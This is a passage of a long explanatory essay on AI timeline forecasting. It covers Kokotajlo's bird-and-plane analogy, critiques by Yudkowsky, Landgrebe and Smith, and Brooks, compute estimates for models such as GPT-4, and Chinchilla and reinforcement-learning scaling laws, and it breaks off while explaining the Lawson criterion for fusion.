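Kokotajlo published the essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* in January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 came out. People who expected a long wait for AI often listed things that brains do and neural networks don't, and Kokotajlo wanted to show that such lists prove very little. Under the essay's two-part test, anyone who still expects the brain's complexity to delay AI has to name a missing ability and explain why it won't come soon. Kokotajlo also suggested, more tentatively, how to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

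### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo presents the same argument twice, between Shorty, who expects the machine to be built soon, and Longs, who doesn't. In one version they discuss AI in 2021, and in the other they discuss flying machines in the late 1800s.

| | Flying machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's proposal | Birds are winged things that paddle through the air, so build a winged machine that does the same | Brains are giant neural networks, so build giant neural networks |
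| Longs on method | Birds flap, but the machines have propellers and fixed wings | Brains seem to strengthen links between neurons that fire together, but networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each setting added to an error |
| Longs on detail | Air seeping between the feathers may matter, and so may tiny eddies that the bird senses | Chemical signals may matter, and so may processes inside cells |
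| Longs on repair | Birds grow new feathers and flesh | Brains grow some new neurons and reassign work after damage |
| Shorty's key variables | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Shorty's milestone | Engines match bird muscle | A network as large as a brain trains for a human lifetime |
| Longs on mysteries | Nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance | Nobody knows why brains learn from so little data |

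Shorty says in both versions that many details will remain after the milestone, but that working them out shouldn't take more than a few years. Longs replies that evolution needed billions of generations, and that engineers may have to breed their machines similarly. For AI, that would mean training successive generations of brain-sized networks, with a whole population in each, which would take far more computing power than Shorty's milestone.

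Kokotajlo copied the objections about method, detail and repair from a friend who had read a draft, then wrote the flying-machine version to match, so the resemblance between the two columns is partly his own work. Le Conte and Newcomb argued mainly from weight, and neither was concerned about air seeping between feathers. Still, the dialogue shows that a person could have made Longs's objections about a machine that was about to fly, which is all it needs to show.

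### The graph of engines

Shorty's forecast for flight uses a parity milestone, the date when engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The anonymous Subscriber had asked for much the same comparison in Scientific American in 1853. Kokotajlo guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he had collected any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines and graph them. The ratio rises over time, and aeroplanes appear at about the point where it reaches the level for birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight but not the decade in which it was invented.

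The guess deserves some credit, since engines might have passed bird muscle in 1850 or in 1930. But it is only one success, about an event whose date he already knew.

Kokotajlo acknowledges limits in the data. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the points for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine is about half of that weight, so these points should be somewhat higher. The bar for birds comes from a single species, but he thinks the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful.

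The choice of which muscle-power figure engines had to match may matter more than Kokotajlo allows. Flight muscles deliver about 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight and several times that in a steep take-off. The Wrights' engine produced roughly 100 watts per kilogram, but Maxim's had produced about 200 nine years earlier. By the steady-flight figure, engines matched muscle by 1894 at the latest, while by the take-off figure they did so close to 1903. Both dates are within a decade of the first flights, which is close enough for Kokotajlo's conclusion about decades but not for Shorty's promise of a few years.

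Flight also did not strictly require matching birds' power for their weight. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle gives about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, but Bryan Allen still flew across the English Channel by pedalling.

### What extra power can buy

Kokotajlo thinks that having more of the key variable makes a working design easier to find. The Wrights' twelve-horsepower engine can illustrate this. A helicopter lifts very roughly ten pounds per horsepower, so their engine would have lifted about 120 pounds driving a helicopter rotor, less than its own weight. An engine of the same weight with a hundred times the power could have lifted 12,000 pounds without wings, and its builder wouldn't have needed the Wrights' wind tunnel or their tables of lift.

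In his illustration, Kokotajlo imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, and mistakenly thought its low-slung weight would keep it upright. A low weight steadies a pendulum because the pendulum hangs from a fixed point, but when this craft tips, the thrust of its rotors tips with it, so no force turns it back. Engineers call this mistake the pendulum rocket fallacy. Small drones stay level because sensors and a computer adjust their rotors hundreds of times a second. With more power, the Wrights could have skipped their work on wings, but they would still have had to work out how to balance the craft, a problem that according to Chanute had defeated Maxim and Langley.

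The general point holds despite the mistake, because Kokotajlo claims only that more designs work when more power is available, so people need less ingenuity to find one. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as strong. For AI, Kokotajlo suggests that if a brain-sized network proves too hard to get right, researchers can try again with ten times the size and ten times the training, and then repeat.

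One reader asked why this should hold for AI when it doesn't hold everywhere. Engineers who could place every atom in a cubic millimetre of matter exactly might still be far from building a microscopic robot that copies itself, since they wouldn't know where the atoms should go. Kokotajlo replied that AI differs because the designs run on computers, so more computation also allows more trials. This is a good answer, but the two uses of computation compete. A team with a thousand times the computation of one human lifetime can either train one network for a thousand lifetimes or try a thousand designs for one lifetime each.

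Chess gives a rough measure of how far computation can replace ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's analysis of the program that won the 1995 computer chess world championship. A modern program could have won with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to well under a thousandth. By this measure, hardware mattered more than ideas. But Christiano added that ideas matter more if the goal is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can't make good use of that much computation. So computation can replace ideas up to a point, beyond which someone has to find a new method.

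### Why evolution would build an intricate brain anyway

Kokotajlo gives five reasons why the human brain would look exactly as it does now even if a simple network ten times its size, trained ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI:

1. Evolved things are usually intricate and hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Engineers still lack a full theory of flapping flight.
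2. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be harder to give birth to. Evolution does better by packing the same ability into a smaller brain with clever specialised parts.
3. Experience is expensive for an animal. A childhood ten times as long gives predators and accidents far more chances, so it pays to build in some behaviour as instinct.
4. Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so its search for clever improvements costs nothing extra.
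5. A blank brain might be very capable and still be bad at leaving descendants, because nothing would make it want food, safety or children. Much of the brain's intricacy may serve to give it the right goals.

The second reason concerns energy. The brain uses about 20 of the roughly 100 watts that a resting adult uses. A brain ten times as large would use 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses now, whereas a data centre can buy more electricity.

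These reasons don't show that a simple design is enough. The second and fourth are even compatible with Longs's view, since if a clever part saves a great deal of size in a brain, a machine without that part might have to be much larger to make up for it.

### How much evidence is "almost zero"?

Kokotajlo writes that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be hard to build. In Bayesian terms, this means a likelihood ratio just below 1, where the ratio is the chance of seeing such a brain if AI is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI is far off. If the ratio were exactly 1, the brain would be no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

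Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that transformative AI is near, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.429. Multiplying by a ratio of 0.99 gives odds of 0.424, which is 29.8 percent. Other ratios give these results:

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI is near, starting from 30 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29.8 percent |
| 0.95 | 28.9 percent |
| 0.8 | 25.5 percent |
| 0.26 | 10 percent |

Defending a ratio of 0.8 requires believing that if a simple design were enough for AI, evolution would have produced a visibly simple brain about one time in five. It is hard to find an organ that supports this. A dialysis machine takes over a kidney's most urgent job with a pump and a membrane, yet the kidney has about a million tiny filters, each with its own tube. So a ratio of 0.95 or higher looks defensible for the brain's intricacy alone. The brain-complexity argument needs a much lower ratio.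 For it to cut someone's estimate from 30 percent to 10, about three-quarters of the brains that a simple machine could match would have to look simple.

Listing many examples can make a weak argument seem strong. If someone counts ten intricate features of the brain as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, their estimate of the chance that engineers can surpass the brain without first replicating its complexity falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent. But the features aren't independent evidence if evolution's tendency to produce intricate things explains them all. The tenth feature should hardly change the estimate of someone who already knows about that tendency.

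Observations about machines can be better evidence than observations about the brain. If researchers had enlarged neural networks for ten years without any gain in some necessary skill, that would be strong evidence that AI was far off, because the way evolution works couldn't explain the failure.

### The two-part test and what Kokotajlo conceded

Some property of the brain may still be both necessary for transformative AI and slow to obtain. But Kokotajlo gives three reasons to expect researchers to obtain any necessary property soon after networks reach the required size and training time: they can search more efficiently than evolution, make the problem easier with still larger networks, and use their own ingenuity, including ideas from biology. He considers data efficiency as an example and sketches an argument that it meets both conditions, though he wasn't yet convinced by it.

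Kokotajlo suspects that in 1895 someone could have written equally plausible arguments about birds' energy efficiency and control. Both would have failed, he says, because aeroplanes didn't need to be as efficient as birds and control turned out not to be that hard. He is right about energy, but control is less clear, because the Wrights took until 1905 to build a machine that turned reliably, more than a decade after engines were good enough.

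The test is also harsher than it looks, because a doubter may not know which property will delay AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of being both necessary and slow to obtain. No single candidate passes the test, yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one will delay AI is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Kokotajlo could answer that a Victorian would have drawn up an equally long list for birds. But the test is a fair demand on someone who claims to know that AI is far off, and less fair on someone who is unsure.

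Kokotajlo calls whatever AI needs besides size and training "special sauce", and he thinks the amount needed is the biggest source of uncertainty about AI timelines. Shorty thinks AI needs only a little, while Longs thinks it needs so much that the milestone hardly matters. The essay attacks a common argument for Longs's view but doesn't estimate how much special sauce AI needs, and Kokotajlo admits that birds and planes are only weak evidence for Shorty's view. He wanted someone to study other cases where people designed a machine with an obvious counterpart in nature. He thought that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence that AI was coming soon.

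Readers questioned whether Kokotajlo was right to treat size and training time as the key variables. One asked whether AI had reached the era of the Wright brothers or was still in that of Leonardo, who probably understood birds better than anyone of his time but had no chance of flying. Kokotajlo replied that GPT-3 was only about a thousand times smaller than a brain, which put AI in the era of the Wright brothers. The reader answered that this assumed he had chosen the right variables, since Leonardo could also have said his wings were getting better, though none of his designs could have worked. Kokotajlo agreed that he hadn't argued for his variables and was still rather uncertain. He wrote in another reply that the essay should greatly change the minds only of people who had accepted the arguments he attacked or had given the milestone almost no chance.

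When Kokotajlo reviewed the essay later, he still endorsed it and was still amazed by how well his guess about engines had worked out. His main regret was the stability mistake, which embarrassed him because the example contradicted the point it was meant to illustrate.

### Flight evolved four times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, whereas only one living species has human-level intelligence. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought the comparison with flight might therefore make intelligence seem easier than it is.

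How often something evolved is a poor measure of how hard it is to build. Wheels on axles are almost unknown in nature, apart from the tiny rotating tails of some bacteria, but people were building carts more than five thousand years ago. An ability may also be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh the resources it uses, and a large brain uses a lot of energy. Humans also evolved recently and have spread over the whole planet, so a second species has had little chance to evolve similar intelligence.

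The objection does weaken the comparison in another way. The four kinds of flyer have very different wings, made of feathers, skin or the stiff material of an insect's shell. An engineer could have seen that several designs work and reasonably hoped for a fifth. Crows and octopuses show that quite different brains can solve problems, but the human brain is the only working example of the full range of human thinking.

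### Yudkowsky and the 20-watt computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Kokotajlo that a machine needn't copy the brain, but he rejects the kind of milestone that Shorty proposes. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes the case through a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The earliest is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

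Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on three things, which can be written as a condition:

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

- C(t) is the computation available at time t. Forecasters can plot it.
- K(t) is what people know at that time about how to build AI. It grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it.
- R is the computation that AI requires, given that knowledge. It falls as knowledge grows, and almost nothing is known about it.

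Human-level AI becomes possible when the available computation reaches the amount required, which is falling. Yudkowsky thinks an estimate of the brain's computation is almost no evidence about that amount, because engineers' machines will use computation differently from the brain.

Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people don't know how either a brain or a future AI uses it, and he objects that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

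Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger of choosing the wrong variable with a Victorian who wants to predict when spaceships will arrive. The Moon travels through space, so he decides that a ship will do so when it is as big as the Moon. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and the maximum length doubles every 18 years. He takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its real size, so he needs 10.8 doublings and predicts spaceships in 2052.

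This is awkward for Shorty, because the flight argument begins from the fact that aeroplanes work differently from birds. If AI works differently from a brain, why should it arrive when computers equal one? For flight there is a reason. A flyer in level flight needs this much power:

power per kilogram = 9.8 × speed ÷ glide ratio

Speed is in metres per second, power is in watts, and the glide ratio is lift divided by drag. The same formula applies to birds and aeroplanes because both have to support their weight in the same air. At the Flyer's speed of about 13.7 metres per second, a glide ratio of 8 requires 17 watts per kilogram, and a ratio of 15, which a good soaring bird might reach, requires 9. Different designs therefore need roughly similar power per kilogram, so it was sensible to wait for an engine as good as bird muscle. Nobody has a similar formula that applies to both brains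 and computers.

Holden Karnofsky, replying for the funder whose forecast Yudkowsky was attacking, argued from experience instead. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as machines used more power, if that power were just approaching the brain's, and if machines were just beginning to succeed at tasks like vision and speech. He thought all of this was true of computation. His reply supports tracking computation, but gives less support to the idea that the brain's amount of computation marks a threshold.

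Designs with little in common sometimes perform similarly. Christiano compared several natural and artificial devices, and Astral Codex Ten concluded from his table that nature is usually better by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with estimates spanning five orders of magnitude. If the same held for thinking, the brain would be a rough guide to R. But the computation used to train leading models has lately grown about 3.6 times a year, so a range of five orders of magnitude corresponds to about nine years of growth.

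### A lifetime of computation

The arithmetic for the human-brain-human-lifetime milestone is short:

1. The brain has up to about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP. The brain therefore performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
3. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds.
4. The total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹, or 10²⁴ FLOP.

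Step 2 is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied it for the same funder, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to Astral Codex Ten. The milestone could therefore be from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that takes about seven years to cross with growth of 3.6 times a year.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. In human lifetimes, this comes to:

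| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | One lifetime (FLOP) | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 30 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.003 | 0.2 | 5 |

By the middle estimate, AI companies passed the computation figure somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

They did it with networks much smaller than a brain. The nearest thing to a synapse in a neural network is a parameter, one of its adjustable settings. GPT-3's 175 billion come to about one for every 5,700 synapses. Kimi K2, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion, or one for every thousand. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4. A small network can use up a lot of computation because training takes roughly this much:

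FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion of them, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A network with 10¹⁵ parameters would use 10²⁴ FLOP after only about 170 million tokens. Shorty's milestone is an enormous network with as much experience as a human, while the companies built much smaller networks and trained them on more text than anyone could read in thousands of years. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so it isn't clear whether he should count the milestone as passed.

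Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Yudkowsky attacked, gave the lifetime figure a weight of only 5 percent and put most of the rest on estimates between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP. She estimated an even chance of transformative AI by 2052. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten remarked that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, OpenAI should have stumbled on human-level AI while making a prototype of GPT-4. GPT-4 could converse, write programs and pass many professional exams, but it couldn't do most people's jobs. Reaching the figure did not by itself produce transformative AI, just as Maxim's engine did not by itself produce a practical aeroplane.

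Progress was fast after that point, however. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were making progress on those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a day. The improvement had come largely from more computation. Yudkowsky had thought a new approach would probably replace neural networks, but none had. This favours Karnofsky's view that computation is worth plotting.

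Cotra's date now looks too late, for a reason that favours Yudkowsky. John Crox's 2025 review of a successor to her model found that effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 that the forecasts assumed. Over five years, that is growth by a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. Most of the error was in the rate at which researchers improve their methods, which Yudkowsky had said was hard to measure. Cotra had taken this rate mainly from a single paper on image recognition, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of her model. With the newer figures, Crox's calculation gives human-level AI in 2030.

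Shorty allowed a few years after the milestone for working out the details. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and four years later no AI has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The period Shorty allowed is running out if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but it began in about 2025 if the brain performs 10¹⁷.

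## Whether intelligence has anything like the physics of lift

The same formula describes the power that birds and aeroplanes need to fly. Critics of the flight argument often see its main fault as the lack of such a shared formula for brains and computers.

Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aeroplane must fly about 22 percent faster to carry 50 percent more weight on the same wing. An engineer can test the wing's shape on a small model, as the Wrights did, and she knows she has enough lift when it equals the weight. But if someone wants a machine to do the work of a good lawyer, nobody can name the quantities that determine whether it will succeed, or calculate how close it is to succeeding.

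Engineers could leave feathers off aircraft because they could check that a wing without them still produced lift. Without a similar check for intelligence, they can't tell which parts of the brain intelligence requires. The brain is then their only guide, so its complexity matters again.

### A claim of mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further and argue that nobody will ever have the mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book, first published in 2022, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a perpetual motion machine. By AGI they mean an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do. They don't expect machines to reach even the general ability of a crow. Their argument runs:

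1. AGI needs technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system changes its own make-up, takes in energy from outside, and responds to surroundings that also change. A clock with a thousand gears is complicated but not complex, because its parts keep their roles and equations describe their motion.

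The flight argument is an objection to step 2, because engineers train neural networks on examples rather than building them from a model of the brain. The book considers and rejects alternatives to emulation, but the success of trained networks at conversation makes step 2 much harder to defend than it was in 2022.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One machine simulates another if it gives the same results, and emulates it if it also gets them in the same way. A pocket calculator and a child both find that 42 times 17 is 714, but the calculator works in binary and the child uses a times table. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only simulation, and that the simulation only has to be good enough to fall within the range of human ability.

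Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, points out that nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith's argument might rule out an exact copy of a particular person's brain without ruling out a new system with human-level intelligence. It is therefore a better argument against uploading a person's mind than against AGI.

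Their example of turbulence, the irregular swirling of air and water, is also a problem for their argument. According to Rapaport, the book calls turbulence one of the simplest complex systems and says nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. Yet the air next to the surface is turbulent over much of an airliner's wing. Engineers don't need to predict each eddy, because they can measure the average force in a wind tunnel.

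### When averages mislead

The averages work for a wing because a turbulent flow today is statistically like the same flow tomorrow. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base the latest version of their argument on the claim that human affairs aren't like this. They call such processes non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one case over a long time differs from the average over many cases.

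They illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a coin toss multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The players' average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, so a large crowd who start with $100 each will average about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But one win and one loss together multiply your money by 0.9, so a player who wins fifty rounds and loses fifty ends up with 52 cents. The average is high because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

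Machine learning trains a network until its average error on a set of examples is small. That error is a reliable guide to new cases only if they come from the same source as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so no sample of past ones can be adequate.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that training gives no guarantee about new kinds of situation. But a process can be non-ergodic and still allow a good strategy. In Peters's gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of his money each round gains 12.5 percent or loses 10 percent, so fifty wins and fifty losses turn $100 into $186. They say this simple example doesn't generalise to complex systems. That may be so, but people also have only the past to learn from. Simon asks whether anyone really copes with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If our rough forecasts count as coping,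 a machine can make rough forecasts too. If they don't, people can't cope either, and AGI doesn't require it.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith also made claims about language, which are easier to check. They argued that computers would fail at conversation, and a passage Rapaport quotes gives the examples of answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question and persistently failing to understand a pun. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the book came out, and today's chatbots usually handle both situations. They still make mistakes, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that such systems are general. Their wider thesis could still be true, but their method for showing what machines can't do led to a poor forecast about language, the area where they applied it in most detail.

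Landgrebe and Smith have not proved step 4 either. They show that known methods fail and cite physicists who doubted that better ones would come. Rapaport points out that they offer no proof like Alan Turing's of 1936, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Squaring the circle, Newcomb's example, was not proved impossible until 1882.

Some defenders of AI also overstate their case when they argue from a theorem or from physics that AGI is achievable. The theorem is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this doesn't show that training will ever find the right settings. The argument from physics is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. This would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶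 particles, which nobody can measure. The evidence that AGI is achievable therefore has to come from what trained networks do.

An anonymous reviewer in *Your Book Review* (2023), an entry in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was mostly unpersuaded by Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The reviewer argued that people often build complex systems they don't understand, so if intelligent machines are complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, they may be possible to build but impossible to prove safe.

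### Brooks and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which rockets can do but aeroplanes can't, so he doesn't claim that it is impossible. He likens AI research in the decades after 1956 to work on balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the advance that solved the engine's power-to-weight problem. He compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of 1910, which were dangerous and crude but about to change the world.

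Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and he thinks chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. The arithmetic supports this. A hydrogen-burning rocket has to start with about six tonnes for every tonne that reaches orbital speed, even ignoring air resistance and the fuel it burns holding itself up. On the larger planet, orbital speed would double, so the rocket would need about thirty-six tonnes.

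However, we know from the physics of lift that aeroplanes can't reach the Moon. At a height of 100 kilometres the air is about two million times thinner than at sea level, so a wing has to move roughly 1,400 times as fast to hold up the same weight. An aeroplane that takes off at 50 metres a second would need to fly at about 70 kilometres a second. That is nine times the speed of a satellite in low orbit, so the aeroplane would leave the Earth before its wings could support it.

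Nobody can do this calculation for neural networks. Brooks writes that we "surely know" that winged aircraft won't get us to the Moon, but the equivalent claim about AI is in dispute. He also says that two hundred years ago nobody could have shown whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. By the same reasoning, nobody today can show that present designs won't reach human-level AI. He admits that he held his beliefs first and then found an analogy to fit them.

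A reader who commented on the essay also pointed out that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful machines between present AI and human-level AI. Builders may learn something from each machine about the next. Building a program that can do a day's work unaided might bring them much closer to one that can do a week's, whereas flying an aeroplane a little higher brings it hardly any closer to the Moon.

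### Scaling laws as a substitute for physics

AI researchers do have formulas that resemble aerodynamics a little. A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a larger model that the team then trained:

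L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results.

The error for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0.

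In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the data, so they recovered 240 results from a chart in the original paper, using each dot's position and its colour, which showed the model's error. They got different constants. The last three rows of the table apply both fits to a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

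| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Error at Chinchilla's size | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Error after doubling N and D | 1.878 | 1.940 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

With the newer constants, the model's size contributes 482.01 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or 0.081, to the error, and its limited data contributes 0.075. Doubling both N and D reduces these to 0.064 and 0.058 but takes four times the computation, which is proportional to N times D. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.4 percent, and further growth could not raise it above 16.2 percent. Halving the avoidable part of the error takes about fifty times the computation.

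The first set of constants was wrong because the program that searched for them stopped too early. The same fault made Hoffmann's margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The wrong constants were also inconsistent with Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team had trained with 20 tokens per parameter based on two other methods.

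These mistakes resemble those the Wrights found in the accepted figures for lift. An engineer can use a fitted formula before anyone can explain it, and correct its constants as measurements improve. Like a wind tunnel, a scaling law lets people learn about a large machine from small ones.

Work since 2025 has confirmed some of the practical advice and cast doubt on the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance of size and data is robust to the details of the fit. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. With the newer constants, it predicts an error of about 2,569 for a network with one parameter trained on one token, although guessing evenly among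 50,000 tokens would score 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement that keeps the predicted error below that of guessing and accounts for the harm done by repeating data too often.

The formula also adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found experimentally that they interact, because extra data helps a large model more than a small one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than fifty papers, concluded that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Extending a scaling law a thousandfold beyond the data is therefore much riskier than applying the lift equation to a bigger wing.

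### Why lower error doesn't tell you what a model can do

An aeroplane needs lift itself, but hardly anyone wants a lower error on text for its own sake. People want a model that can do arithmetic, find a fault in a contract or write a working program. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the error is an imperfect measure of performance on language tasks, which is why the Chinchilla team also tested their models directly on such tasks.

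An ability can appear suddenly even if the error falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a calculation right. If it gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent a step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Someone who looked only at finished calculations would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress. The Chinchilla law doesn't predict how reliable each step will be or how many steps a job requires.

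Some abilities get worse for a while as models grow. In one test, researchers asked models to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending because they had learned it better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such "inverse scaling" and the sudden appearance of abilities as topics separate from the error formula. It also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models cost less to run.

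Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that AlphaZero used, with problems to solve in place of games. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time looking for a scaling law for this kind of training. Their curve is S-shaped:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

Here C is the computation spent, M is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts by solving 20 percent of the problems, its ceiling is 60 percent, and s is 1. It reaches 40 percent when C equals M, 52 percent at four times M and 57.6 percent at sixteen times M. The researchers used the early part of training to predict the results of much longer runs, up to 100,000 hours of chip time.

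This is closer to the lift equation than the Chinchilla law is, because the score counts problems solved. But the problems were mostly mathematical ones with answers that a computer could check, and the ceiling isn't a physical constant, since some changes to the training method raised it, while others only made the model approach it faster. So a forecaster who sees a curve flatten can't tell whether the task or the method sets the limit.

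### Nuclear fusion, where the physics is known

AI has fitted formulas but no theory behind them. How much that matters depends on whether engineers need a theory. The history of flight suggests they don't, since most of the explanation of lift that designers could use came after 1903. One of Kokotajlo's readers raised fusion against him as the opposite case, imagining a Shorty who says that the key variables for fusion are temperature and pressure, and that control problems just require better magnets.

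Fusion has an unusually clear target. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when a fusion fuel produces enough heat to make up for what it loses. The usual fuel is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. When their nuclei join, they release a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays and heats the fuel. For the fuel to keep itself hot:

1. A cubic metre with n nuclei and n electrons at temperature T holds heat of 3nT. If this leaks away in a time τ, the loss per second is 3nT ÷ τ.
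2. The helium heats the fuel at a rate of about n² × T² × 10⁻²¹, when physicists measure T in kiloelectronvolts (keV), a unit of energy that they also use for temperature, and T is between 10 and 20.
3. The heating at least equals the loss when n × T × τ is about 3 × 10²¹ or more.

At 15 keV (about 170 million degrees Celsius) and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the fuel must hold its heat for about two seconds.

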